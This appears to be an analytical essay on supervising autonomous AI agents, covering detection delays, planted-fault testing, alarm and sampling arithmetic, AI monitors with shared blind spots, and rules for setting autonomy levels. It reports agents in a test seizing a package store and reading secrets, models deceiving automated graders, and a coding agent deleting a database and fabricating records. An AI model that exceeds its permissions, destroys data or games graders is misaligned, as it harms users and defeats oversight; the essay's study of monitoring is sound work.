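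The alert of 19 July is a second example of a fault caught quickly, and its timing is better documented. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of account permissions at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Most security teams would probably be satisfied with that delay, which is short for a fault that spreads at human speed. It was still long enough for the agents to read the 956 secrets and take full control of one of the underlying machines.

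OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package store on 5 July, partly by luck. Agents had held administrator control since 26 June. They generated so much traffic that the store stopped working late on 4 July, and the people repairing it found the intruders' accounts. A smaller or quieter group of agents would not have overloaded the store and could have stayed there longer.

### Where the first report came from

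In the sightings described in OpenAI's report, the signals were network activity, an outage and unusual use of permissions. The report does not credit an agent with raising the alarm in any of them. At Knight, the first sign was an automated email that nobody had intended as a warning, and the second was an account filling up with trades. Hugging Face combined signals from several layers of its security systems.

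The agents' own text contained evidence. OpenAI says the models were highly explicit in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. Their 70,000 messages were also in a store that OpenAI ran. But OpenAI studied most of this material after the incident. In terms of the four-step path, the symptoms were recorded, and the failures came in the later steps of presenting them to the right people and understanding them.

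Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did, and there are reasons to expect the harmed party to notice first. It has records that the operator lacks, and it has to deal with the damage whatever the cause. Northgate, which was not paid, is in the same position. It knows what it should have received, so it can notice the missing money without understanding the payment agent.

The harmed party can't be relied on to notice a fault, though. Hugging Face runs a large technical platform and had built its own system for spotting intrusions. But the Australian government apparently learned about the Medicare portal from outside, almost three months after the event. When an agent reads something it shouldn't, nothing may be missing or broken, so the owner is less likely to notice than an unpaid supplier is.

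Even a party that notices it has been harmed may be unable to tell whose system is responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, and they discussed OpenAI's own data. Each company held part of the evidence, as Hugging Face found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its investigation and OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in its own.

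The two companies connected what each knew only because OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Sharing identifying details sooner could shorten such delays with little effort. If Hugging Face already had the network name on 16 July and had published it or sent it to the main AI developers, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it up to four days earlier.

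### Cases missing from the sample

These cases are a biased sample of faults in autonomous systems because they include only faults that someone has found. If another agent entered another portal on 18 June and the fault takes six months to discover, nobody will hear of it until December. A collection of recent cases will therefore make delays look shorter than they are.

Selective publication tends to bias the record in the opposite direction, toward faults that went unnoticed for longer. Companies seldom announce a fault that they caught in an hour and that harmed nobody, so the public cases are mostly serious ones, and a fault has more time to become serious if nobody notices it.

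An invented example shows how much the two effects together can distort the public record. Suppose 100 faults begin on 1 January. Operators find 60 of them within a day, 30 after 60 days and 10 after two years, so the median delay is less than a day. Suppose also that one in 60 of the quick cases becomes public, along with one in three of the 60-day cases. By July, the public record contains one quick case and ten slow ones, with a median delay of 60 days. Someone who relied on it would think that the typical fault took two months to find, and would not know that ten faults were still undetected.

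The operators in the sample are also unusual. The 2026 cases come from two companies that build the most capable models and employ security teams. OpenAI had also switched off some of its normal safeguards for the July tests to measure what the models could do. A firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers will probably never see a swarm of 1,200 agents, but it also has no team watching its network on a Sunday. How quickly it discovers a fault may depend on how soon a supplier complains.

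## What active supervision consists of

In active supervision, the operator looks for trouble on a schedule and with tests, whether or not anyone has reported any. Passive supervision relies on the system, its alarms or the people it affects to report trouble, as when a company waits for a supplier to complain. The payment agent merged the two Northgates on Tuesday 3 March and paid the wrong one on Friday 6 March, and the company learned of it from a letter three weeks later. If a clerk had compared every changed account number with the supplier's own paperwork each Monday, the company would have found the error on 9 March. A Thursday check would have found it the day before the payment.

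That comparison fixes the second step of the path, presentation, because the new account number was already in the log but nobody had a reason to open the log. Other parts of active supervision fix other steps, and an operator who picks the wrong part may gain nothing. For example, training the clerk to notice more doesn't help if the number never appears on the clerk's screen.

### Four conditions and three practices

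In their Data & Society primer, Passi and Singh list four conditions for supervising an agent effectively. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control includes limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions and forbidding others. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

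Intervention depends on the other three conditions, since a person who can't tell what the agent has done won't know when to press the pause button. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, the builders mostly emphasised intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

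They also describe three practices, which happen at different times. In steering, which happens before the agent starts, the user sets boundaries, such as a budget for tool calls, and gives guidance, such as background information or a partial solution. It is hard to know how much to specify. The agent may misread the goal if it gets too little guidance, but writing very detailed guidance means doing much of the work yourself. Members of the biology laboratory debated how much detail to put in their test tasks, because a very detailed prompt could give away the solution. In one small experiment there, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run because the agent processed more text.

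A user monitoring an agent in real time has to interpret a lot of information before it goes out of date, and the agent may change its plan in the meantime. Passi and Singh recommend showing only the cues that let someone recognise a failure in time to act. Builders can easily provide a scrolling list of tool calls, but it does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept false information.

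Post-hoc auditing, the practice that researchers and companies discuss most, reconstructs an agent's work after it is done, which can be too late to prevent harm. The records are scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls and the agent's memory, and users often can't tell from them why the agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

This framework is based on fieldwork and earlier research. Passi and Singh did not measure how many faults each practice catches, so it is most useful as a checklist. They add that the organisation deploying an agent should decide in advance who may halt it, revoke its credentials or require it to repeat a job. Otherwise the user becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

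### Signals from outside the system

An independent signal is evidence of the system's behaviour that the system neither produces nor can alter. It repairs the recording step when the agent's own records are missing or wrong. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a case, first reported by Fortune, that shows the need for such a signal. An investor was using Replit's coding agent to build software on top of a database of contacts. He wrote his main constraints in capital letters, and the agent performed well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted the records of 1,206 executives and created 4,000 fake ones.

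Comparing the database with a copy on a machine the agent couldn't reach would have revealed the deletion. Counting the records might not have, because the fake records would have raised the total if they were in the same table.

An operator can also waste an independent signal by comparing it with a record the AI controls. The bank produces the company's statement, and the payment agent can't change it. But if the clerk checks the account numbers on the statement against the agent's supplier file, everything matches, because both list the second Northgate's number under the name Northgate. The clerk has to compare the statement with something the agent doesn't control, such as the bank details on the original invoices. Phoning a few suppliers each month to ask whether their money arrived would be better still, because it checks whether the payments had their intended effect.

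Some faults show up only as a missing event, which leaves no entry in a log. An alert can record that the event didn't happen. For example, if the first Northgate has been paid by the 6th of every month for two years, the company can set an alert for any month in which its bank reports no payment to the usual account by the 8th. In March, that alert would have gone off two days after the misdirected payment.

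The same device partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about who notices when an alarm stops working. A monitoring program can send a short message every hour to a separate machine, which raises an alert if the messages stop. Suppose 1% of messages get lost for harmless reasons, independently of each other. Alerting after one missing message would produce a false alarm about every four days. Waiting for two in a row would reduce that to about one every 14 months, but would delay the alert by an hour when the monitor has really failed.

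### Checks on results and on procedure

A supervisor can also check a condition that must hold if the work is sound. This helps with noticing and understanding problems, because the supervisor knows what to look for and what a failure would mean.

Passi and Singh watched Ryo, the lead researcher on the laboratory's project, use such a check. The agent had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo looked at a simple two-second plot of how far forward or back the tips of the two front legs were. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything.

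Ryo could also see the next stage of the analysis, which converts position into speed, smooths out the noise and labels the leg as planted when its speed is below 20 millimetres a second. A trained classifier might have worked as well, but he could look at this cut-off on a graph and see whether the labels fitted the movement. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so he also had to check that the walking periods lined up with the speeds.

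The leg plot takes seconds to read and requires no knowledge of how the agent did the work. But it can miss the one-frame shift that occurs when data moves between Python and MATLAB, because the legs still alternate after everything has moved by a frame. Any check of this kind misses faults that leave the tested condition true. For example, the payment company might check that the total paid equals the total invoiced, but this would still be true if the money for one Northgate went to the other. It would be better to check that each company registration number on the invoices has its own bank account. To detect the frame shift, someone could convert a test file with one marked frame and check whether the mark stays in the same place.

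Results can satisfy every such condition even when the agent reached them badly, so supervisors also need to review its procedure. Passi and Singh distinguish a method, an agreed way of doing a task that others can reproduce or contest, from an agent's "working", which may include shortcuts and improvised steps. They suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, though users would still have to judge whether those steps were appropriate.

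Rerunning a task is sometimes easier than reading how the agent did it. The laboratory distinguished between whether the agent succeeds repeatedly with the same prompt and whether it still succeeds when someone words the task differently. Changing the data can reveal even more. When the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, leaving that fly out would probably have changed its answer much more than it would have changed a true average.

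### How many alarms are real

Every one of these checks will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If faults are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones even when the check is accurate. Let p be the share of tasks that are faulty, s the share of faulty tasks that the check flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of sound tasks that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

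p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that one task in 1,000 is faulty, and that the check catches 95% of faulty tasks but wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 tasks, first with that check alone and then with a second check that has the same error rates and errs independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Faulty tasks flagged, of 100 | Sound tasks flagged, of 99,900 | Alarms that are real |
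|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the task | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Both checks flag it | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Either check flags it | Nearly 100 | 3,956 | 2.5% |

With one check, a person has to open about 22 alarms to find one real fault. After dismissing 21 false ones, they may well dismiss the next without much thought. Staff at Knight Capital, who generally did not review their system's automated emails, may have learned a similar habit. Requiring both checks to agree removes 98% of the false alarms and loses about five of the 95 faults. Acting when either check raises an alarm catches almost every fault but nearly doubles the number of alarms.

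The improvement from 4.5% to 69% depends heavily on the two checks raising false alarms independently. Suppose half of the false alarms come from something harmless that sets off both checks, such as a supplier's first invoice. The second check then confirms about 1,000 false alarms instead of 40, and only 8% of the confirmed alarms are real.

Making the check more sensitive would hardly help either. Even with 100% sensitivity, only 4.8% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%. The operator could get about the same result by applying the original check only where faults are more common. For example, if one in 50 payments to recently changed accounts is faulty, 49% of the alarms on those payments will be real. However, the check would no longer cover other payments.

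### Planted faults

An operator can plant faults to test whether people notice them. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. One of its aims is to counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory task reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on half of the trials, but 30% when they appeared on one trial in 100. Some of those misses may be hasty responses, since people often catch their mistakes if given a chance to correct them. But *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training doesn't remove the problem.

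Planted threat images make threats less rare, give screeners immediate feedback and provide a measure of how many threats they catch. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that measure is reliable and valid, using four years of records from a European airport where 728 screeners were shown about 1.2 million planted images. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the system revealed whether it was planted. If it was, the screener had to inspect the bag again with the planted image removed.

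The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners with higher scores on the planted images were more likely to catch them, even after the researchers controlled for the type of item and the difficulty of the test. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of catching an item by nearly half, which would turn a 79% chance into about 85%.

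Scores on the planted images were higher than on the covert tests, though, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats should not expect to catch 90% of real ones. Many planted images look artificial. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, a research summary, warns that it may not yet be possible to make them realistic enough for screeners to feel that threats are more common. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it added no threat image. For these reasons, they do not think planted images can replace covert tests, which also cover searches by hand.

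Supervisors of AI agents could use the same technique. Anthropic ran one such test when it planted a dangerous command, which most testers approved, and an operator could run them routinely. The payment company might put a wrong account number into one payment in 50 and have its system block that payment from reaching the bank if the clerk approves it. If the clerk rejects it, the correct payment goes back into the queue for a proper check.

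The results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the clerk misses. If the clerk catches 60% of planted errors and has found six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, and four got through. But the airport figures suggest that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. If the clerk catches only 40% of real errors, there were about 15, and nine got through. A person also needs to see many planted errors before their score is reasonably reliable, about 100 in the airport study.

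### Returning the task to a person

People notice more of an automated system's failures after doing its job themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using much the same simulator task as the complacency experiments. In three 30-minute sessions, each person did other tasks by hand while trying to catch the engine malfunctions that the automation missed.

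In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over. A control group left the task automated throughout. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) includes a conference paper by the same team and a fourth colleague that gives percentages for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. All the groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had taken over the task caught about 62%, clearly more than the control group.

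Experienced pilots did better overall but showed a similar benefit. The improvement faded with time, but in a further study the team sustained it by handing the task back to people twice. None of these studies shows why this works. Doing the task by hand may restore a person's involvement, or it may remind them how often engines malfunction, much as planted images remind screeners that threats exist.

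A manual period improves the person's monitoring afterwards, but they miss some malfunctions while working alone. In an earlier study by the team, people doing the engine task by hand caught a little over 75% of malfunctions. Suppose the automation catches 14 out of 16, as the better version did in the complacency experiments, and the person monitoring it catches 35% of the rest. Together they catch 92%. During a ten-minute manual period the total falls to about 75%, and afterwards it rises to 95%. The average over the manual period and the following 40 minutes is 91%, slightly worse than if the person had never taken over. If the automation catches only nine out of 16, the same calculation shows an improvement from 72% to 82%.

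Frequent switching can also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's report, people or a computer switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control several times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches, though the effect seemed smaller when people controlled the switching. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) likewise describes such cycling as a problematic long-term strategy because each hand-over has drawbacks.

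Office work allows an easier arrangement. A clerk can match 20 invoices by hand while the agent processes the same 20, then compare the answers. The agent keeps running, so no handover is needed, and the clerk's answers provide an independent check. The clerk would have a good chance of noticing that two firms called Northgate have different addresses, if both were in the sample. The practice might also help the clerk stay skilled.

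### Stops that the agent initiates

When an agent stops to ask a question, it shows a person something they might never have looked for. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to submit receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit or what other rules apply, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

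During training, Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making an assumption. Claude asks questions more often as tasks get harder, whereas people interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Claude's pauses therefore add review points on complex tasks, where people seem to add few themselves.

Relying on these stops is still passive supervision, because the operator is waiting for the system to report trouble. The agent also won't stop for a fault that gives it no reason for doubt. An operator can supervise the stops actively by testing them, for example by occasionally giving the payment agent an invoice with an ambiguous supplier name and counting how often it asks for clarification. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably different agents reveal their uncertainty,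 so an operator can't look this up.

The software around a model can also impose stops that apply whether or not the model is uncertain. In the receipts example, it could require Claude to flag every expense above $100 or to get confirmation before submitting any claim. However, such rules bring back the repeated prompts that people tune out. Anthropic addresses this in Claude Code with a mode in which Claude presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before anything happens. This moves the user's attention to the strategy, but the user may still miss a fault that first appears during execution, such as a bad rule for matching suppliers.

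### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI monitor can read every log entry at any hour, without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and pass the suspicious ones to a person. A much larger share of symptoms is then examined. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. However, a person may still not learn about a fault that the monitor detects. Hugging Face's AI-based system flagged the July attack, but the alert did not reach the staff on call.

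The alarm arithmetic applies to these monitors too, and a busy agent can produce thousands of actions a day for them to check. A second AI model added to confirm the first one's alarms or look for what it missed may well make the same mistakes, because models often learn from similar data by similar methods.

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. Now suppose 15% of all faults are of a kind neither monitor can recognise, and their other misses are independent. Each still misses 20% overall, but slightly over 15% of faults now get past both. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring that figure below 15%.

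A simpler but different monitor may therefore add more than another capable model. In Advani's study, a classifier based on word frequencies was considerably better at spotting false reports of success than any of the five language models acting as judges. Giving a monitor different evidence may help even more than using a different model. Two AI monitors that read the payment agent's supplier file will find one Northgate with a valid account number, even if they were trained very differently, but a monitor that also reads the registration numbers on the invoices might find the fault.

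Passi and Singh argue that builders should not leave auditing to the agent itself. Having a second copy of the same model read the first copy's account of its work is only a small improvement on that. Operators can measure how good a monitor is by planting faults for it to find, as airports do to test their screeners. They can also have a person check a random sample of the tasks the monitor passed, since reviewing its alarms will never reveal the faults it missed.

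## How much supervision is enough

A person who checks a random sample of an agent's work and finds nothing wrong may have checked sound work, or may not have checked enough of it. Let p be the share of tasks that are faulty, s the reviewer's sensitivity (the chance of recognising a faulty task on seeing it) and n the number of tasks reviewed. If the reviews are independent, the chance of finding at least one fault is

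1 − (1 − ps)^n

If one task in 1,000 is faulty and a reviewer recognises 80% of faulty tasks, checking 300 tasks gives only about a 21% chance of finding a fault. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,740 reviews, or about 125 hours at two minutes each. A reviewer who recognised only 13.6% of faulty tasks, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a planted command, would need about 22,000 reviews for the same chance.

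A clean sample is also weak evidence that faults are rare. If one task in 80 were faulty, the same reviewer would have about a 5% chance of finding no faults in 300 reviews.

The formula treats each faulty task as a separate accident, but many faults repeat until someone corrects them. If reviewers check a random share q of all tasks with sensitivity s, a repeating fault affects 1/(qs) tasks on average, counting the one where they catch it. Checking 5% of tasks with 80% sensitivity gives 1/(0.05 × 0.8), or 25 tasks. At that rate, a fault that misdirects ten payments a day would last two and a half days on average. The Northgate error, which affects one payment a month, would last about two years unless someone complained.

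### Sampling by risk

Reviewers find more faults if they look where faults are common. Suppose the company makes 100,000 payments a year, 100 of them faulty. Only 4,000 go to recently changed accounts, but these include 80 of the faulty ones. A clerk who checks 300 payments picked at random from the whole year still has a 21% chance of finding a fault. If all 300 come from the changed accounts, the chance rises to about 99%, and the clerk finds about five faults a year instead of one every four years.

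With this method, the clerk can never find the 20 faults among the other 96,000 payments. Someone also has to know beforehand that changed accounts are risky, so the method works best for kinds of fault that the company has already seen or imagined. No sample of payments, however the clerk picks it, will include an invoice that the agent keeps putting off.

The clerk could spend 240 reviews on the changed accounts and 60 on a random selection of the rest. The chance of finding a fault among the changed accounts would still be about 98%. The other 60 reviews would have only a 1% chance of finding one of the 20 existing faults, but if a new fault began to affect one in 20 of the supposedly safe payments, they would have a 91% chance of revealing it. A small random sample is unlikely to find rare faults, but it can show that a category is no longer low-risk.

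There is also a point at which more checking costs more than it saves. A review is worth its cost c if

p × s × H > c

where H is the loss that catching the fault prevents. If a review costs $2 and one payment in 1,000 is faulty, it pays for itself only when catching a fault saves more than $2,500. For the changed accounts, where one payment in 50 is faulty, $125 is enough.

### How many systems one person can supervise

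Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. The formula is

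fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent can run for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise ten agents, attending to the other nine while the first one runs.

This is an upper limit for identical systems that don't depend on each other, and it assumes that they need help one after another, with no gaps or queues. If each of the ten instead needs attention at random for a tenth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. *Reverse to Advance*, a 2026 robotics paper, estimates from tests on single robots that ten of them would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could come at once or how long the waits could be.

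Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both delays go in the denominator with the interaction time. If each agent in the example waits four minutes on average, fan-out falls from ten to six (45/9 + 1).

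In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of military drones, counting the waits reduced an operator's predicted capacity by up to 67%. Capacity fell by 36% even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, because operators still failed to notice problems. The paper also cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, a person would reach that level with seven agents and be busy all the time with ten.

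*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports the opposite result, that the maximum team size always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. But it analyzes how much the robots' timings vary and the order in which a person serves them, whereas most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's model came from lapses in awareness. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people could manage. They distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can, and the further apart these are, the fewer robots the person manages in practice.

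All of these corrections still assume that trouble is visible when the person's attention returns. Neglect time ends when performance drops, so someone has to be able to see the drop. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that looks effective because it is quickly getting closer to its target, but it is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. They found that users frequently spotted such problems before the robot did.

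A merged supplier record is harder to spot than the dead end on a map. The payment agent keeps completing payments at its usual speed, so if speed is the measure, its neglect time never ends and one clerk could supervise any number of copies. The formula therefore gives the highest fan-out to the systems whose faults are hardest to see. If the five minutes of interaction are only enough to answer the agent's questions, and comparing its account numbers with the original invoices takes another 20, fan-out drops to 45/25 + 1, or 2.8, so the clerk can properly supervise two agents.

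### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have to decide how many people to employ for each vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each agent probably had fewer vehicles on the road than that, because some of the fleet would have been parked or charging. With over 400,000 rides a week, there were at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. In China, regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to commentary published by Human Progress, but have since loosened the requirement.

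Waymo's ratio is weak evidence of how many vehicles a person can watch, because its staff don't watch them. Waymo told Congress in a letter that these staff "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" (quoted in Business Day, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). The car requests advice in ambiguous situations and can reject it. The 70 agents therefore have to be enough to answer these requests, but they would not necessarily notice a car that made a mistake in a situation it had not classed as ambiguous.

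Outsiders can't calculate the fan-out either. Seven American companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that calls for federal safety standards. If each answer takes one minute, one person would be fully busy with 43 vehicles that each ask every 43 minutes. If each answer takes ten seconds, the same person would be fully busy when each vehicle asks about every seven minutes. Waymo's published figures fit both cases, so they don't show how often its cars need help.

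The senator's report also describes a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The vehicle had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent, although Waymo's cars can reject such advice. More staff might have reduced the wait for an answer without making it more accurate.

The February ratio may already be out of date. By August 2026, Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company that adds staff in proportion to its vehicles will fall behind if unfamiliar streets cause each vehicle to send more requests for help.

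### Medical AI that acts alone on some cases

An operator can also reduce the need for supervision by letting a system act alone only on cases that meet set criteria. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning each patient's case to the AI alone, the clinician alone, or both together. The criteria take account of the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of the AI and of the clinicians.

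Their example is COBIx, a tool that examines microscope slides of bowel biopsies and classifies each as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. The proposed procedure works roughly like this:

1. A quality check sends unsuitable slides, such as those that are out of focus or show other tissue, to a pathologist.
2. A pathologist also takes cases in which the patient's history suggests a disease that COBIx has not learned to detect. One example is graft-versus-host disease, which can follow a transplant.
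3. If COBIx is confident that a slide is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the tool's finding on display. If COBIx is unsure, a pathologist reviews the slide and can ask for the prediction.
4. If COBIx is confident that a slide is normal, it may issue the report alone, but only if the doctor who looked inside the bowel during the endoscopy also saw nothing abnormal. Otherwise a pathologist reviews the slide.

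The fourth step has the best safeguard, because COBIx doesn't produce the endoscopy report. The tool's confidence score would be much weaker protection on its own. Jia and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers would have to check that a score of 0.9 means the tool is right 90% of the time.

The paper reports no trial of the full procedure. To support the general idea, it cites a study in which an AI handled some breast-screening cases alone and referred the rest. Compared with radiologists working unaided, sensitivity improved by 2.6% and specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, by 1.0%.

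COBIx would reduce pathologists' workload only modestly. Bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, and 30% to 40% of them are normal, so COBIx could report at most 3% to 4% of all samples without a pathologist. Jia and colleagues warn that these are probably the quickest cases for a pathologist to review. If a normal biopsy takes two minutes and any other takes ten, removing the 35% that are normal saves about 10% of the time spent on biopsies. Trainees would also see fewer normal slides, which could distort their sense of what is normal and lead them to diagnose disease too often.

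Someone still has to audit the reports that the AI issues alone. If the AI missed disease in one of every 1,000 such reports and an auditor recognised 80% of the misses, the auditor would need to review about 3,740 reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Whether supervision can keep up

How much time an agent saves under close supervision depends on how hard its work is to check. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to process an invoice by hand and two minutes to check the agent's version. Checking every invoice still saves two-thirds of the time. But if the clerk can check the agent only by repeating the work, checking every invoice saves nothing. Jia and colleagues complain that even AI that only advises gives overworked clinicians the extra job of checking it. Checking a sample takes less time, but some faults are too damaging to leave to a sample. In those cases, some people's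 objection that close supervision uses up all the time saved may be right, and the agent isn't worth using.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects on different grounds, arguing that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise systems that people cannot oversee. Anthropic's test with the planted command supports his concern. If a company assumes that its approvers catch 90% of dangerous actions and they actually catch 13.6%, almost nine times as many get through as the company believes. The approvers do some good, but the company may have deployed the agent only because it overestimated them.

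However, people succeed at some kinds of oversight. The airport screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items in covert tests. Green's objection is strongest against a rule that requires a person to be present but doesn't require anyone to measure what that person catches. An operator can answer the objection for a particular system by planting faults and publishing the share that the person catches, though a low share ought to stop the deployment.

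In a 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarize the argument, risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit because they preserve meaningful human oversight.

The first premise has exceptions. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices, discusses a robot that performs eye surgery. A surgeon who intervened in real time might know too little about the robot's current state and make things worse. The chapter suggests that the most effective supervision would be continuous oversight and periodic review of patients' results. The remote agent who gave advice about the school bus also seems to have added an error.

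Even if the premise were always true, a small increase in risk could be worth accepting for an agent that can do little damage, such as the one that posts briefings on new laws. The case against full autonomy is far stronger when an agent's actions have severe and irreversible effects. Safin and Balta would narrow an agent's powers as its autonomy rises, for example by letting it prepare a contract filing but not submit it. This keeps some of the benefit that a general ban would give up.

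A more permissive view is that supervision is enough if a person can intervene when it matters. Waymo's arrangement is close to this, but it leaves collision avoidance to the car. The company told Congress that advice from remote staff usually reaches a car within seconds. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, so staff can help a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed, but they can't respond fast enough to prevent a collision.

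The ability to intervene is enough only if a person can notice a fault, work out what to do and stop the system before the fault causes serious harm. Knight Capital's staff noticed their unwanted trades almost at once but took 45 minutes to stop the router, which was far too slow. If the payment agent's bank holds each transfer for three days, a daily check would leave plenty of time to intervene.

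### A rule for setting the autonomy level

Several published frameworks turn these considerations into a procedure. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one for ExxonMobil, where they work. They first assess what an agent can technically do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the oversight available and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. If it isn't, they lower the allowed level. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, with a person in full control, they advise against deploying the system without a redesign.

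*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest risk tier. An agent whose actions are irreversible but which scores 1 on everything else would average less than 1.2, so an average would make it look safe. But long-term memory also scores a 3, so a harmless note-taking assistant with long-term memory could end up in the same tier as an agent that makes irreversible payments.

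The rule below uses the sampling arithmetic to include the amount of supervision as well. It uses Feng and colleagues' five levels, and its figures are invented for illustration. Let U be the loss from one faulty action after the operator has recovered what it can. U combines severity and reversibility, since it is small if the harm is minor or easy to undo. Let T be the largest average loss the operator will accept from a repeating fault before someone finds it.

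1. If U is greater than T, checking afterwards can't be enough, because even a perfect reviewer would find the fault only after one unacceptable loss. A person has to approve each such action beforehand, so the highest level is 4, the approver.
2. If U is no greater than T, the agent can run at level 5, the observer, as long as reviewers check at least a share U / (T × s) of its actions. This follows from the average of 1/(qs) faulty actions before discovery.
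3. If the staff don't have time for those checks, the operator has to give the agent fewer tasks, narrow its powers or make its actions easier to undo.
4. If too much harm would get past the approvers at level 4, the level has to come down further.

Suppose the company makes 10,000 routine payments a month, averaging $4,000, and recovers 75% of any money that goes astray. It also makes 50 large payments of $200,000 with the same recovery rate. T is $20,000, and the clerk has a sensitivity of 80% and takes two minutes per check.

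| Payments | Loss per fault (U) | Supervision required | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $1,000 | Check 6.25% afterwards, about 21 hours a month | 5 |
| Routine, with a delay that raises recovery to 90% | $400 | Check 2.5% afterwards, about 8 hours a month | 5 |
| Large | $50,000 | Approve every payment beforehand | 4 |

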